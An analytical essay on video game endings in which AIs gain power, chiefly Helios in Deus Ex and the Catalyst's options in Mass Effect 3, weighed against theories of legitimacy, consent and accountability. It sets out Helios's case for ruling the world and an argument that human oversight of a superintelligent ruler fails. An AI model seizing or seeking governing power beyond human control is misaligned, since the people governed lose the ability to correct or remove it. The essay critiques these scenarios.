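# AI-governed endings in video games: Deus Ex, Mass Effect and what players' choices show about machine rule

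## What the player is asked to decide

An AI-governed ending is a video game ending, chosen by the player, in which an artificial intelligence or a human joined with one gains lasting authority over a society. The two best-known games with such endings are *Deus Ex* (Ion Storm, 2000) and *Mass Effect 3* (BioWare, 2012). In both, the choice comes when the enemy has lost or is about to lose and the old order has collapsed, and the player must decide who governs from then on.

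In *Deus Ex* the enemy is Bob Page, a billionaire close to taking over the world from a base at Area 51 in Nevada. PC Gamer's *The Deus Ex decision* describes three parties in the last level who want Page stopped and need the player to do it, each with a different successor in mind. Tracer Tong, a hacker allied with the Hong Kong triads, wants to blow up the hub that carries all the world's electronic communication, so that government shrinks back to the size of a city. Morgan Everett, a leader of the secret society called the Illuminati, offers a share in ruling in secret. An AI named Helios proposes to merge with the player's character and run the world openly.

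### Choosing an ending and reading one

The player character, whom the player controls, is JC Denton in *Deus Ex* and Commander Shepard in *Mass Effect*. In a branching game, the writers prepare several continuations for the same moment, and the player's actions determine which one follows. Sometimes the difference is small, as when Denton's colleagues speak to him differently depending on whether he kills freely or holds back.

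The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Deus Ex* entry describes side plots that typically rejoin the main story and lead every player to one last decision. Players therefore reach the same three options whether their Denton was a pacifist or killed freely, which makes their choices easier to compare. *Mass Effect* carries decisions across three games, but its finale also narrows to a handful of options.

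When a game ends with a machine in power, the player has to put it there, whereas a novel's reader has no part in the ending. A fan page titled *Deus Ex* reproduces a document in which Chad Warren of Ion Storm briefed the game's testers on the player's decision. Warren wrote that only Denton, the player's character, can set the world right, and "All you have to do is figure out what 'right' means".

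Acting on the answer takes some effort, so players don't end up merged with an AI by accident. The critic replaying the game for Rock Paper Shotgun's *Is Deus Ex Still The Best Game Ever?* remembered the ending as something close to clicking one of three lines of dialogue, but found a string of tasks spread over a huge level. According to the fan-run Deus Ex Wiki, to merge, a player must deactivate the uplink locks, engage the primary router and then go to Helios. Tong's plan requires cutting the coolant to the reactors and disabling the failsafes.

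The game does not indicate which answer is right. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction holds that there is no right answer and that any of the final sequences could count as the best. PC Gamer's staff disagreed completely when they discussed the question.

All this makes the choice deliberate, but it is still weak evidence about real politics. One person decides for an entire fictional world and bears none of the consequences, and the people who would live under Helios cannot object. A player who regrets the decision can load an earlier save and choose again, and some players presumably pick machine rule just to see the cutscene that follows. The writers also decide whether the machine keeps its promises. A player's choice can show which arguments for machine rule appeal to someone who has nothing to lose by accepting them, but not whether that person would accept such a government at home.

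### Two worlds in trouble

*Deus Ex* takes place in 2052. A plague called the Gray Death is killing people everywhere, and the only vaccine goes to the rich and powerful. Denton, whose body carries microscopic machines that enhance his strength and senses, starts as a recruit in a United Nations anti-terrorist force. He learns that the plague is man-made and that his employers are involved. Majestic 12, a group that broke away from the Illuminati and now answers to Page, is behind them.

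The opening scene shows Page using the vaccine to gain compliance. In Chris Todd's script for the scene, Page says that a senator with the disease became pathetically willing to cooperate once there was talk of moving him up the vaccine list. Page expects the public to do the same: "In the end, they'll beg us to save them." His last step is to merge with Helios, an AI that formed when two earlier AIs fused and that has seized control of the world's communications. Helios therefore offers Denton the same merger that Page was preparing for himself.

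The *Mass Effect* trilogy (2007 to 2012) is set late in the 22nd century, when humanity shares the galaxy with many other species. The Reapers, a fleet of sentient machines, destroy all advanced civilisations about every 50,000 years. Over the three games, Shepard tries to convince people that the Reapers are coming and then to stop them.

Two other kinds of machine matter to the ending. The geth are a machine race built by the quarians, who tried to shut them down when they showed signs of thinking for themselves and lost the war that followed. The geth are enemies in the first game, but in the third, a player who has made the right earlier choices can reconcile them with the quarians. EDI is the AI aboard Shepard's ship, whom the crew distrusts at first but comes to treat as a colleague and friend. By the finale, a player may have good reason to think that people and machines can live together.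 The Catalyst, the AI that directs the Reapers, believes the opposite, and it offers Shepard up to three options. Destroy kills the Reapers and all other synthetic life, including the geth and EDI. Control puts Shepard in command of the Reapers. Synthesis fuses organic and synthetic life. The Extended Cut, a free addition released in June 2012, lets players refuse the offer.

### What changes hands

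These endings differ in what the player hands over. The simplest case is giving power to an AI alone. Neither game offers this as a final option, but *Deus Ex* shows a limited form of it before the end. PC Gamer notes that Helios, with no human partner, has already ordered the Hong Kong police to clear the roadblocks and outlaw the triads. A player weighing that kind of rule has only the AI's goals and the extent of its knowledge to judge.

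A merger joins a human mind and an AI into one agent that then rules or acts. The Helios ending is a merger, and so in effect is Control, where Shepard gives up bodily life to direct the Reapers. A merger appeals because the ruler contains someone the player knows after dozens of hours of making that person's decisions. But it is unclear how much of the person stays in charge. PC Gamer's drawbacks of joining Helios include that nobody knows the AI's motives or how much control it would leave to Denton.

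Synthesis instead changes everyone, in the hope that a changed population will no longer need a ruler. The sequel *Deus Ex: Invisible War* (2003) has a comparable plan, to link all of humanity through a shared consciousness. Strictly speaking, these are not AI-governed endings, because no AI becomes the ruler. They belong in the same discussion because one person still imposes a permanent settlement on everyone, and this settlement alters every living body. It is much harder to see how anyone would undo such a change than how a bad ruler might fall.

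### The right to rule

Legitimacy is the right to rule, not the ability to rule well. In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) describe the underlying question as why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do. Philosophers distinguish legitimate authority from merely effective authority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains at length. Page has effective authority over his senator, who obeys his orders, but it would be odd to conclude that Page has any right to that obedience.

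Social scientists often use "legitimate" in another sense, which goes back to Max Weber, where a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe that it is. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses this sense and argues that recognition depends on whether governance appears reasoned, authored and answerable. An AI that cannot explain its decisions can therefore look arbitrary even when the decisions are correct. Players' choices could at most be evidence about belief, so even if every player chose Helios, it would still be an open question whether Helios had the right to govern.

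The usual case for a machine ruler is that it would know best. The philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), in Cato Unbound, applies the objection to a proposal to give economists more votes: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes experts, whose advice a layman is free to ignore, from political authorities, who impose duties. Helios would not need a right to rule if it only gave advice, but in the game it wants to govern, so it needs some justification besides intelligence, and there are four main candidates.

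The most obvious basis for a right to rule is good results. Suppose two cars collide at a junction and a passer-by, appointed by nobody, starts directing traffic. Drivers follow her signals because they get past more safely than they would by guessing, and on one view that is enough to give her the right to direct them. The best-known version of this idea is Joseph Raz's, which holds that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement.

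This is probably the most favorable basis for justifying a machine ruler, because people can judge it by its record without understanding its reasoning. But Tony Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Raz's test assumes people can still assess the record independently, which becomes doubtful when the ruler's mind far exceeds theirs. John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron also raised an older objection to basing legitimacy on total benefit, which is that the argument may satisfy those who gain but offers no justification to those who lose.

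A fair procedure can bind people without promising a good result. If two friends both want the last concert ticket and toss a coin for it, the loser has no complaint, even though the coin is no guide to who would enjoy the concert more. Some theorists think laws bind in a similar way, because people will never agree on which outcomes are good and only a fair method of deciding can oblige the losing side. Estlund asks why, in that case, nobody wants to replace elections with coin tosses. He answers that a procedure also needs some tendency to get things right, and he uses the jury as his model. A jailer who thinks a convict is innocent may not open the cell, because the verdict binds even when it is wrong, but it would not bind if trials were no better than chance. Denton's decision comes from neither kind of procedure, since he gets to decide only because he fought his way into the building.

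Another issue is the consent of the people affected. A surgeon who knows exactly what is wrong with a patient still may not operate until the patient agrees. As Estlund says, the doctor's right comes mainly from consent, not expertise. Denton can consent for his own body and mind, but neither he nor the player can consent for anyone else.

Almost no government would pass a test of consent. David Hume objected that most states began in violence, and few people alive have ever agreed to the one they live under. Some philosophers therefore require less than actual agreement. Estlund argues that if refusing an authority would be morally wrong, the authority holds as if people had accepted it. A defender of Helios could say that refusing it would be wrong while a plague is raging and Page is threatening to take power. One reply comes from A. John Simmons, who argues that an arrangement can be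 morally worth having without giving a particular ruler a claim on particular people. Estlund also requires that the merits of the arrangement be visible from every reasonable point of view, and an AI that came into existence during the story and has barely governed anything is far from meeting that requirement.

Accountability is the power of the ruled to question, correct or remove the ruler. Members of a tennis club have this power over their treasurer if she must show them the books each year, explain any odd payment, and give up the post if they don't like the explanation. Rost, following Mark Bovens, divides accountability into the same three parts: transparency, answerability and the possibility of sanctions. Rost treats accountability as a test alongside legitimacy, but the two are hard to separate in Philip Pettit's political theory. For Pettit, people are unfree whenever someone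 has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it, so people under a perfectly kind ruler whom nobody can challenge are still unfree.

The lack of an election is only part of the problem. Central banks and courts are also unelected, and legislatures accept them because they can watch what those bodies do and take the power back. Rost argues that such oversight requires the governors and the governed to have roughly equal mental abilities. Under a superintelligent ruler, the separate checks start to fail together, since each depends on humans being able to follow what the ruler is doing. This is a conceptual argument about a hypothetical case, not an experimental finding, and it applies only if the gap in ability is that large. Tong has a simpler version of the same worry. He wants "government on a scale comprehensible to its citizens" and is willing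 to cause a global blackout to get it.

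## Deus Ex: merging with Helios

Four AIs appear in *Deus Ex*, and Helios is the last. The earliest is Morpheus, a prototype surveillance system that Morgan Everett keeps in a vault in his Paris house. Players can finish the game without finding it. Those who open the vault have a short conversation with Morpheus that doesn't help with the mission but contains much of the thinking behind the ending.

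Morpheus greets visitors by reciting their files. When Denton objects to spying, it replies that people enjoy being watched, and that it has recorded them smiling as it told them who they were. It thinks people need to be observed and understood, and that God once met this need but software that sifts their data can meet it now. Denton answers that surveillance may produce fear and obedience but never reverence. Morpheus sees little difference, because it thinks the gods existed mainly to watch, judge and punish. It says people worshipped gods and later fame, and it expects them to worship self-aware machines next. Denton says Morpheus underestimates people's love of freedom. Morpheus replies that individuals want judgement, because no group could hold together without it, and describes God as a dream of good government.

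This has some merit as psychology, but Morpheus's evidence comes from guests at the home of a man who leads a secret society, and they are probably not typical. People can also want to be judged without accepting just any judge. Someone who shows a friend the draft of a novel wants that friend's opinion, and would be furious if the landlord read it too. At most, Morpheus gives a reason to think an all-seeing ruler could be popular, which is legitimacy only in Weber's sense.

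Everett doesn't fully understand his own machine. In an in-game notebook reproduced on Stephan T. Lavavej's fan page, he writes that Morpheus has been moody and that he can't find the cause. Morpheus can't tell him either, because simulating itself would take a system orders of magnitude more complex. Everett is also reluctant to run a full set of tests, since Morpheus might be aware enough to find them unpleasant. If even the prototype's maker can't explain it and hesitates to examine it, its successors are likely to be hard to hold to account.

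Majestic 12 built the next AI, Daedalus, to search the world's communications for terrorists. Daedalus concluded that Majestic 12 were terrorists themselves and began helping Denton. Bob Page countered with his own AI, Icarus, and assured an ally that his improvements to it "might surprise even Everett". The two AIs later merged on the network to form Helios. A supporter of Helios could point out that Daedalus applied its definition of a terrorist to its own makers, which few human police forces would do. A sceptic would answer that those makers had lost control of it, and that Icarus, the other half of Helios, was a weapon for a man who wanted to rule the world.

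### The offer in Area 51

In the 2011 prequel, *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, the player picks an ending by pressing a button in a single room, after a character explains what each button does. *Script* (2011), an essay on that game, points out that in the original, Denton learns of his options gradually over the whole Area 51 level. This lets Helios approach him more than once.

At first, Helios tells Denton what he will do and explains why it should run human affairs as though the matter were settled. Denton argues back, and neither persuades the other. *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes*, an essay that contrasts Helios with a machine named AM, emphasizes that when Denton says he'll think about it and walks away, Helios waits. It doesn't punish him or go ahead without him. According to the essay, Helios has understood that it lacks the capacity to want the right things, and that more computing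 power won't provide it.

By the time the merger becomes possible, Helios has stopped giving orders. "You are ready," it says in the exchange that PC Gamer transcribes. "I do not wish to wait for Bob Page." It adds that with human understanding and access to the network, the two of them can administrate the world. *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes* describes the new tone as something close to vulnerability.

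Helios may be patient with Denton only because it needs him. Page's technicians have almost finished preparing to connect Page to Helios. In a report that Denton can find in the base, one of them estimates that the last checks will take five or six hours and adds that connecting Page may not be such a good idea. Helios needs a human partner, would rather not have Page, and has very little time, so it has good reason to be polite to Denton. Its patience would be better evidence of good character if it could have taken Denton by force, but it probably couldn't, since it depends on him to release the locks that hold it back.

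The tasks for all three endings are in the same part of the base, so a player can look over every option before choosing. GameBanshee's walkthrough, *Merge with Helios AI*, uses one three-level map of Sector 4 for all of them and moves only the numbers that mark the player's route. To side with Everett, according to the Deus Ex Wiki, Denton shuts down four blue fusion reactors and throws a switch, which kills Page. To side with Helios, he mostly removes restraints on the AI. He releases the uplink locks and starts the router, which gives Helios the network access it asked for, and then only the merger remains. The wiki describes the outcome as an omniscient, objective and absolute ruler of the earth.

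### Helios's case

Helios never sets out its reasoning in order, but its remarks to Denton add up to an argument with five premises:

1. Human beings govern badly, because ambition drives them into one quarrel after another, each coming closer to total destruction.
2. They know this about themselves, which is why they invented checks and balances.
3. Those institutions are a crude remedy, the best that people could manage before they had computers.
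4. A machine has no ambition, so it can make the same decisions better.
5. The machine lacks human understanding, and a person who merges with it can supply that.

Helios concludes that it and Denton should govern together.

Denton asks who gave Helios its orders, because he suspects that human ambition is behind them. Helios answers that its directive is to make the world safe and prosperous. Denton also says that democratic institutions can make the struggle for power peaceful and even constructive, and that people just need to put theirs back in order. He doubts that a talking computer program is the answer to the world's problems. Helios replies that people designed democracy out of distrust for one another.

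Helios's argument only partly matches James Madison's. Defending the new United States Constitution in 1788, Madison wrote that government would be unnecessary if men were angels. But he added that a government must control itself as well as the governed, and he wanted rival offices to keep each other in check. Helios also distrusts people with power, but it uses that distrust to justify the greatest concentration of power in history, with no rival to check it.

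Calling institutions crude also treats them only as a slow way of computing decisions. A shopkeeper who loses a planning dispute has heard the reasons, and she can appeal or vote against the council next year. A better decision from Helios would not give her any of that. Denton's reply about peaceful competition hints at this, but he barely develops it.

It is also doubtful that a ruler without ambition would govern well, because rulers do much harm by mistake. A newspaper story on Lavavej's page describes a military robot that patrols Paris under martial law with a visual database of wanted criminals. It mistakes three people on their way home from a night out for terrorists and shoots them dead. When it runs out of ammunition it keeps trying to fire, and a soldier at the control station can't shut it down. The prefect of police insists that the deaths in no way compromise the robots' effectiveness.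 Helios is far more capable than this robot, but the robot had no ambition and still killed three people by mistake.

Helios may have ambitions of its own. It says it doesn't wish to wait for Page, so it has at least one wish, about who will rule with it. Its directive also needs interpreting. Another of the game's documents is an essay by Anna Navarre, an agent in Denton's anti-terrorist force, who wants every citizen of the world under surveillance. She denies that this would reduce liberty, because people would be free from danger and could sleep with their doors open. A machine ordered to make the world safe could easily reach the same conclusion without any lust for power.

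### Tong's villages and Everett's conspiracy

Denton tells Tracer Tong that his plan to black out the world sounds like overkill. The plan's great merit is that it doesn't depend on anybody's character. Page owes his power to the communications hub, and Tong expects that as long as such a hub exists, somebody "will have the world in the palm of his hand", whether Page, Everett or someone else.

The game's documents support him. An engineer has found a quirk in the encryption of Aquinas, the protocol behind Page's control of the media, and tells a colleague that it works like a back door. Anyone who knew about it could open all the traffic and rewrite whole messages. The engineer thinks it is a mistake and considers reporting it to Page to earn some credit. Killing Page would not close the back door, and after a merger with Helios, the new ruler could use it.

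Tong also has a point about scale. If a village treasurer steals the money for a bridge, everybody can see that the bridge is missing, and they can confront the treasurer. Villages would probably still have some corruption, although PC Gamer's summary of the plan describes such a society as immune to it. But the corruption would at least be local, and people could move away from it.

But the blackout would come in the middle of a plague. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Deus Ex*, a page of fans' interpretations, notes that Tong's plan would undo his work towards a cure, because nobody could distribute it in time without the infrastructure. Tong seems to expect that many people will die. The Deus Ex Wiki quotes his last broken message to Denton, in which he speaks of starting again in villages and asks Denton to find him "if you survive". PC Gamer adds small wars to the probable consequences. The people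 who would suffer have never heard of Tong, and he'd have no way to ask for their consent once the network is down.

Everett would keep most things as they are. He asks Denton to spare the base and Helios, kill Page and join him in ruling from behind the scenes, in what he calls "a compassionate conspiracy". His best argument, as PC Gamer summarises it, is that voters don't understand how government works and so elect whichever demagogue has the most superficial appeal, while a hidden committee of the intellectual elite has presided over falling crime and rising living standards. This option avoids both a collapse and a machine ruler. It is also the only one of the three that leaves a group of people in charge of the whole world, and members of a group can restrain one another.

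Other documents make the compassion doubtful. Everett keeps a fellow member of the Illuminati, Lucius DeBeers, frozen in his house. In a note, he allows his assistant to adjust DeBeers's life support if DeBeers keeps complaining, but by no more than a degree, "as I don't want him thawing out". Everett is also interested in cloning people who could carry the same implants as Denton, and an email to him proposes selecting suitable parents from data that the Illuminati gathered during smallpox vaccinations in the 1940s. An Illuminati agent sabotages an undersea laboratory, killing most of its staff, and writes to one of the scientists that her sacrifice is necessary for a higher cause.

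Page began as DeBeers's protégé, so the committee failed to restrain one of its own members. Because it works in secret, nobody outside could step in. Everett's offer to rule is worse than Helios's in this respect, since people who live under an open dictator at least know whom to blame.

### Knowing better

Tong, Everett and Helios all believe they know better than the public what should happen next. All three are therefore open to the charge of committing the expert/boss fallacy, which Estlund discusses at length in *Democratic Authority* (2008).

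Helios has a strong claim to the knowledge. A technician who breaks into its archives finds almost a hundred years of files and messages before its security shuts her out. The lockout also suggests that its subjects would see little of what Helios knows. But all five of its premises concern the quality of its decisions, so even if they are all true, they only give people an excellent reason to ask Helios for advice.

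Estlund also objects to proposals to give educated people more votes. Education may improve a person's judgement, but educated people as a group may also share a bias that nobody has identified, and it could do more harm than their education does good. A citizen can reasonably reject their rule on that suspicion, without proving that the bias exists. The same suspicion fits Helios well, because the AIs that formed it learned about human beings largely by intercepting their communications. Someone who knew a family only from its phone calls would know far more about its emergencies than its ordinary evenings. A ruler might not notice such a gap in its knowledge, and a test that relied on the same data wouldn't reveal it.

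Helios's best reply would be that none of the candidates has a right to what he asks for, though it doesn't say this in the game. Denton has no way of calling an election. If the lack of a right disqualifies Helios, it also disqualifies Everett, and Tong has no more right to black out the world than Helios has to govern it. Since all three fail this test, it can't help Denton choose, and he may as well ask who would do the most good over the coming year. The answer is probably Helios, because the world has a plague to cure and a working network through which to organise the cure.

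This is a good argument for letting Helios act in an emergency. If a bus driver faints, a passenger may grab the wheel and steer to the kerb without being appointed, but that doesn't entitle her to keep driving the route. Helios asks to administrate the world and doesn't say for how long. It could instead have asked to distribute the vaccine, keep Page's allies out of power and then hand over to governments that people choose for themselves.

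The reply also leaves out a difference between the options. Tong's option does people terrible harm, but the survivors are free to set up any government they can agree on. Under Helios, far more people would be alive and they would be healthier, but they could no longer decide who governs. Estlund's objection doesn't settle which matters more, but it does mean that Helios's intelligence can't justify permanent rule, and neither can the emergency once it is over.

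### What Denton adds

The merger puts a human being inside the government, which might help, depending on what Denton would do there.

Denton could be a check on the machine. Many charities require two signatures on a large cheque, and the rule works because either person can refuse to sign. Denton can refuse until he merges, since Helios needs him to release the locks and then to agree. The merger removes this veto, the only one a human has in the story, because it leaves a single agent. If the part that used to be Denton disagreed with the rest, nobody outside would find out, and he couldn't resign.

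Denton could instead be the source of the ruler's values. In that case Helios's argument is inconsistent, because it recommends a machine on the grounds that machines want nothing for themselves, but then relies on a man's desires. If his wishes decide what the new ruler does, human ambition returns to government with more power than it has ever had. If Helios keeps only the wishes it approves of, it is judging by standards that it was supposed to lack. It might be possible to keep a person's compassion and leave out his ambition, but Helios doesn't explain how it would tell them apart.

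Nobody checks whether Denton is suitable, either. Helios invites even a Denton who has killed freely. Page, the man Denton has come to stop, also helped form the conscience that Helios wants to use, whichever account of Denton's origins is true. In an old email on Lavavej's web page, Page orders the killing of Denton's parents and has the boy moved to a school in Switzerland, where Page's people can oversee his development. Other documents suggest that Majestic 12 grew Denton in a laboratory within a few years and implanted his memories. Lavavej tries to reconcile the two accounts but admits that they don't fit together well.

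Perhaps "human understanding" means something more modest, such as knowing how a decision feels to the people it affects. An AI evacuating a town would govern better if it understood why an old man won't leave without his dog. But Denton is only one person, and an unusual one, a government agent with microscopic machines in his blood. Helios would do better to consult a great many people, which is roughly what it tries to do in the sequel.

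### How the ending took shape

The AI that Denton merges with began as a human villain. Lavavej's page reproduces the first design proposal for the game, under the working title *Shooter*. Its antagonist, known only as Adam, belongs to a circle of secret rulers and sincerely wants to save the world from itself. He intends to offer humanity an orderly life, free of pain and suffering, and to kill those who refuse, and the player has to stop him. The proposal names *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which a defence computer takes over the world, as one of its models.

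In a later version, *Shooter: Majestic Revelations*, Adam had become an AI, and Denton could merge with it aboard a space station named Helios, according to the Deus Ex Wiki. The wiki dates the best-known copy of the design document to November 1997, more than two and a half years before the game came out. Wawro (2016), in *Annotated version of an original Deus Ex design doc surfaces*, mentions that the document's third act took place on a space station. GameBanshee's *The Deleted Scenes of Deus Ex* recounts that Harvey Smith, the lead designer, argued for a smaller story without the space stations, partly for technical reasons and partly because he wanted it to be more intimate. The station was cut, and the AI apparently inherited its name. Over these drafts, the promise of order changed from a villain's ultimatum to an offer that a decent person might accept.

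Warren Spector, the project's director, wanted a fourth ending in which Denton sided with Page. The Deus Ex Wiki cites a recorded playthrough with Spector for this, and says that Page would presumably have merged with Helios himself. The developers ran out of time, but a trace of the idea survives in the finished game, where Page pleads with Denton and offers him control of Europe. The fourth ending would have made an interesting comparison with Denton's merger, because the same machine would have merged with a different man. Most players would presumably have found Page's version monstrous. Anyone who rejects it but accepts Denton's has to admit that the arrangement's safety depends on one person's character.

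Spector has consistently refused to say which ending is best. In a December 2000 retrospective, he described *Deus Ex* as a game about players expressing themselves. He took a similar position for the game's 25th anniversary, in PC Gamer's *Deus Ex devs say they weren't trying to make a statement*: "What I think is the right future for humanity is irrelevant." Joshua Wolens, who wrote the article, doubts that developers can keep their politics out of a game, because their views affect which choices they offer.

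The endings support Wolens's argument. Denton defends democratic institutions when he argues with Helios, yet the player can't restore them. The player can choose only a secret committee, a dictatorship or the end of large-scale government. Even a player who agrees with Denton about democracy has to pick one of these, so choosing Helios doesn't show that a player prefers it to an elected government.

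The quotations that close the endings are also slanted. The Illuminati ending quotes Satan in John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says it is better to reign in hell than to serve in heaven. Tong's ending gets a more flattering quotation from Kahlil Gibran, about people who once obeyed kings and emperors and now kneel only to truth. That is an odd choice for an ending that destroys most of the means of finding out what is true.

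The game pairs Helios with Voltaire's remark that if God did not exist, it would be necessary to invent him. This fits Morpheus's theory that people want a judge and will build one if they have to. But Voltaire was defending belief in a God whom kings would have reason to fear, whereas Helios would be both judge and king, with nobody above it. A document in Area 51 gives a much darker version of the same idea. Its writer, hiding from the creatures that Page's scientists made, has decided that Page is God, "the God we made", and that this God does not tolerate weakness.

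Sheldon Pacotti, who wrote the AIs' dialogue, told Vice that even while writing it he had been sceptical that AI would take the form of a humanlike intelligence. At the time of the interview, an autonomous, self-motivated AI seemed as distant to him as it had in 2000, and probably further off than the 2050s. He was speaking before the 2016 release of *Deus Ex: Mankind Divided*, and AI has changed so much since then that his timetable is of little use now.

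Pacotti's other expectation doesn't depend on the timetable. He thought AI would arrive slowly, helping people with mundane things while "subtly robbing us of decision-making power", and his example was drivers who blame the GPS for a wrong turn. He expected AI to end up running the world, especially in business, with no ideology beyond macroeconomics and logistics. On this account, nobody would ever get Denton's chance to agree or refuse when a machine asks, because people would have given up their decisions one at a time.

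## Invisible War: government by reading everyone's wishes

*Deus Ex* has three endings, and its 2003 sequel, *Deus Ex: Invisible War*, starts from a mixture of them. According to the sequel's official guide, which the Deus Ex Wiki quotes, JC Denton destroyed the communications network, merged with Helios and intended to rebuild society with the Illuminati, but the merger went wrong and "JC-Helios fell into a coma-like state". Harvey Smith, the sequel's director, said the game combined the endings because he found that more interesting than using any one of them alone, according to a 2003 preview cited by the wiki.

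War and a worldwide depression followed, known in the game as the Collapse. The wiki attributes it to the destruction of the networks, while The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction blames the failed merger for the networks' breakdown. By 2072, when the sequel begins, the rich live in walled enclaves and the poor in slums outside. PC Gamer reads this as the writers' judgment on Tracer Tong's plan, since the blackout produced aggressive corporations instead of the self-governing communities he had hoped for. But the blackout was one of three changes made at once, so the game doesn't show what Tong's plan would have done on its own. Tong himself now works for JC.

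The Illuminati lost their hold on the world's governments but regrouped. Chad Dumier runs the World Trade Organization (WTO), which governs the enclaves. Nicolette DuClare leads the Order, a religion with a large following among people outside them. The two organisations are supposedly enemies, but their leaders are secretly partners.

### JC's plan

The player character is Alex D, a clone from the programme that produced JC and his brother Paul. Alex has trained at an academy that turns out to be a front for ApostleCorp, an organisation the brothers founded. Alex follows the trail to Antarctica, revives JC and hears what he wants to do. The Cutting Room Floor's *Notes:Deus Ex* reproduces an early script containing the fullest version of his explanation, so the released game may word some of it differently.

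The first step is to put nanotechnology into every human body. In the script, only one person in twenty can tolerate the legally sold "biomods", microscopic machines like those in JC's body. ApostleCorp has a version that rewrites the recipient's DNA so that anyone can tolerate it. Paul was to receive it first, but it nearly killed him and his colleagues had to freeze him. It worked in Alex, and JC can now distribute it worldwide from a surviving part of the old network, deep under Liberty Island in New York.

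The biomods are supposed to make people roughly equal in body and mind. When Alex compares this to putting everyone on antidepressants, JC asks whether it is freedom when one child is born poor and another gets genetic enhancement, training and education from birth. Leila Nassif, who ran Alex's academy, grew up poor and joined ApostleCorp for this reason. She hopes biomods could also end mental illness, and perhaps violent crime and the need for a large police force.

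The last step is to connect everyone to Helios. JC promises a "pure democracy that runs on daily input from the electorate". Helios would register people's attitudes to major legislation at least once a day and handle all legislative, executive and judicial work worldwide. That makes Helios a ruler in the full sense, even though it is supposed to take its instructions from everyone.

The nature of the connection is less clear. In the early script, people reach Helios through special terminals, like "very advanced voting booths in every home", and otherwise live as before. PC Gamer describes a shared consciousness, and in the released game's ending Helios gains access to all human thought. Terminals would let people decide when to consult Helios and perhaps what to tell it, which a permanent link to their thoughts would not.

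JC's reasoning has also changed since Area 51, where Helios wanted to replace bad rulers with a better one. JC now wants to improve the people being ruled. He still sees the separation of powers only as a way to thwart ambitious individuals, and he thinks government could be far simpler if everyone had a lucid, knowledgeable and emotionally sound mind.

But people without cruelty or ambition would still disagree. Two sensible, well-informed parents can want different things from the same town budget because one has a sick child and the other a child starting school. Courts and legislatures restrain villains, but they also settle disputes of this kind, which better minds would not end.

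ApostleCorp's treatment of its own trainees is also worrying. Alex and three others knew that they would receive biomods, but nobody told them that these would rewrite their DNA or that researchers were watching them in their living quarters. When Alex complains that Nassif could have told them, Nassif replies that security was already too lax. JC now proposes to do to the whole world what his organisation did to these four trainees without their informed consent.

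### The other futures on offer

The leaders of the main factions gather at Liberty Island, and Alex can side with any of them, whatever the player has done before. To choose JC, the player only has to talk to him at the entrance to the statue and then use the Helios uplink machine, according to GameBanshee.

If Alex sides with the Illuminati, they use the old network to build a worldwide surveillance state and control communication and the economy. In The Cutting Room Floor's script, they defend this fairly candidly. Dumier says that the average citizen in a society of billions is never free, if only because the government is so much bigger than he is. DuClare promises prosperity and "a sense of freedom", and thinks that history rarely offers anything better. JC would answer Dumier that Helios can pay attention to each citizen individually. But someone whose wishes count for one ten-billionth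 of a decision has very little power over it, however well Helios understands her.

The Knights Templar want to stamp out biomods. Their leader, Saman, left the Order after it began dealing with the WTO. In the script, one of his followers has infiltrated a school as its headmaster and plans to kill students who might receive biomods. The headmaster denies that this would be murder because he thinks people with biomods are hardly human. In the Templar ending, a theocracy applies this thinking to the whole world and persecutes everyone it considers impure.

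Alex can also kill the leaders of all the factions. The war that follows leaves the earth a wasteland, and the Omar, black-market traders who have rebuilt themselves as cyborgs with a shared mind, inherit it. Earlier in the script, one of them asks Alex to scan a mutant's corpse because its tissues resist radiation and extreme temperatures and could make the Omar more adaptable. Such preparations help them survive in the wasteland.

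Of these futures, only JC's gives ordinary people any say in government. But judging whether it amounts to democracy means comparing it with democracy rather than with a theocracy or a wasteland.

### Adding up the wishes

When Alex suggests the plan sounds like enlightened despotism, JC replies that all governments have power, and that a machine could use it without relying on generalities. He cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote about American democracy in the 1830s and thought that people use general ideas because their minds are too weak to take in every case, while God does not need them because he sees each person separately and completely. JC thinks Helios could see people this way too, and that its justice would fit each individual.

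This would have advantages. A minimum driving age keeps some careful 16-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it, whereas Helios could judge each driver separately. But a general rule lets people know in advance what they must do and check that they are treated the same as their neighbours. If Helios fined two neighbours different amounts for the same offence, neither could tell whether the difference was fair. Tocqueville was describing God, not recommending a form of government, and in the same book he warned of a mild, all-providing state that would watch over its citizens and keep them in permanent childhood.

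Helios would also need at least one general idea, a rule for combining people's wishes. Suppose that a district of 100 people outside Cairo's walls has the money for one project, which could be a clinic (A), housing (B) or a school (C). Helios knows exactly how every resident ranks them:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Clinic (A) | Housing (B) | School (C) |
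| 35 | Housing (B) | School (C) | Clinic (A) |
| 25 | School (C) | Clinic (A) | Housing (B) |

A majority of 65 prefer the clinic to housing, since the first and third groups both rank it higher. Likewise, 75 prefer housing to the school. But 60 prefer the school to the clinic, so the majority preferences form a circle. Whatever Helios builds, at least 60 of the 100 residents would have preferred one of the other projects.

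Familiar methods of voting don't settle the matter, because they disagree:

- If only first choices count, the clinic wins with 40.
- If a first choice is worth two points and a second choice one, housing wins with 110 points, against 105 for the clinic and 85 for the school.
- If the residents vote on the clinic and housing first and then compare the winner with the school, the clinic wins the first round and the school wins the second.

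Helios could therefore justify any of the three projects with the same complete and accurate record of what people want. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet a short list of modest requirements. These include that no single person's ranking should always prevail and that the group's choice between two options should not depend on what people think of a third.

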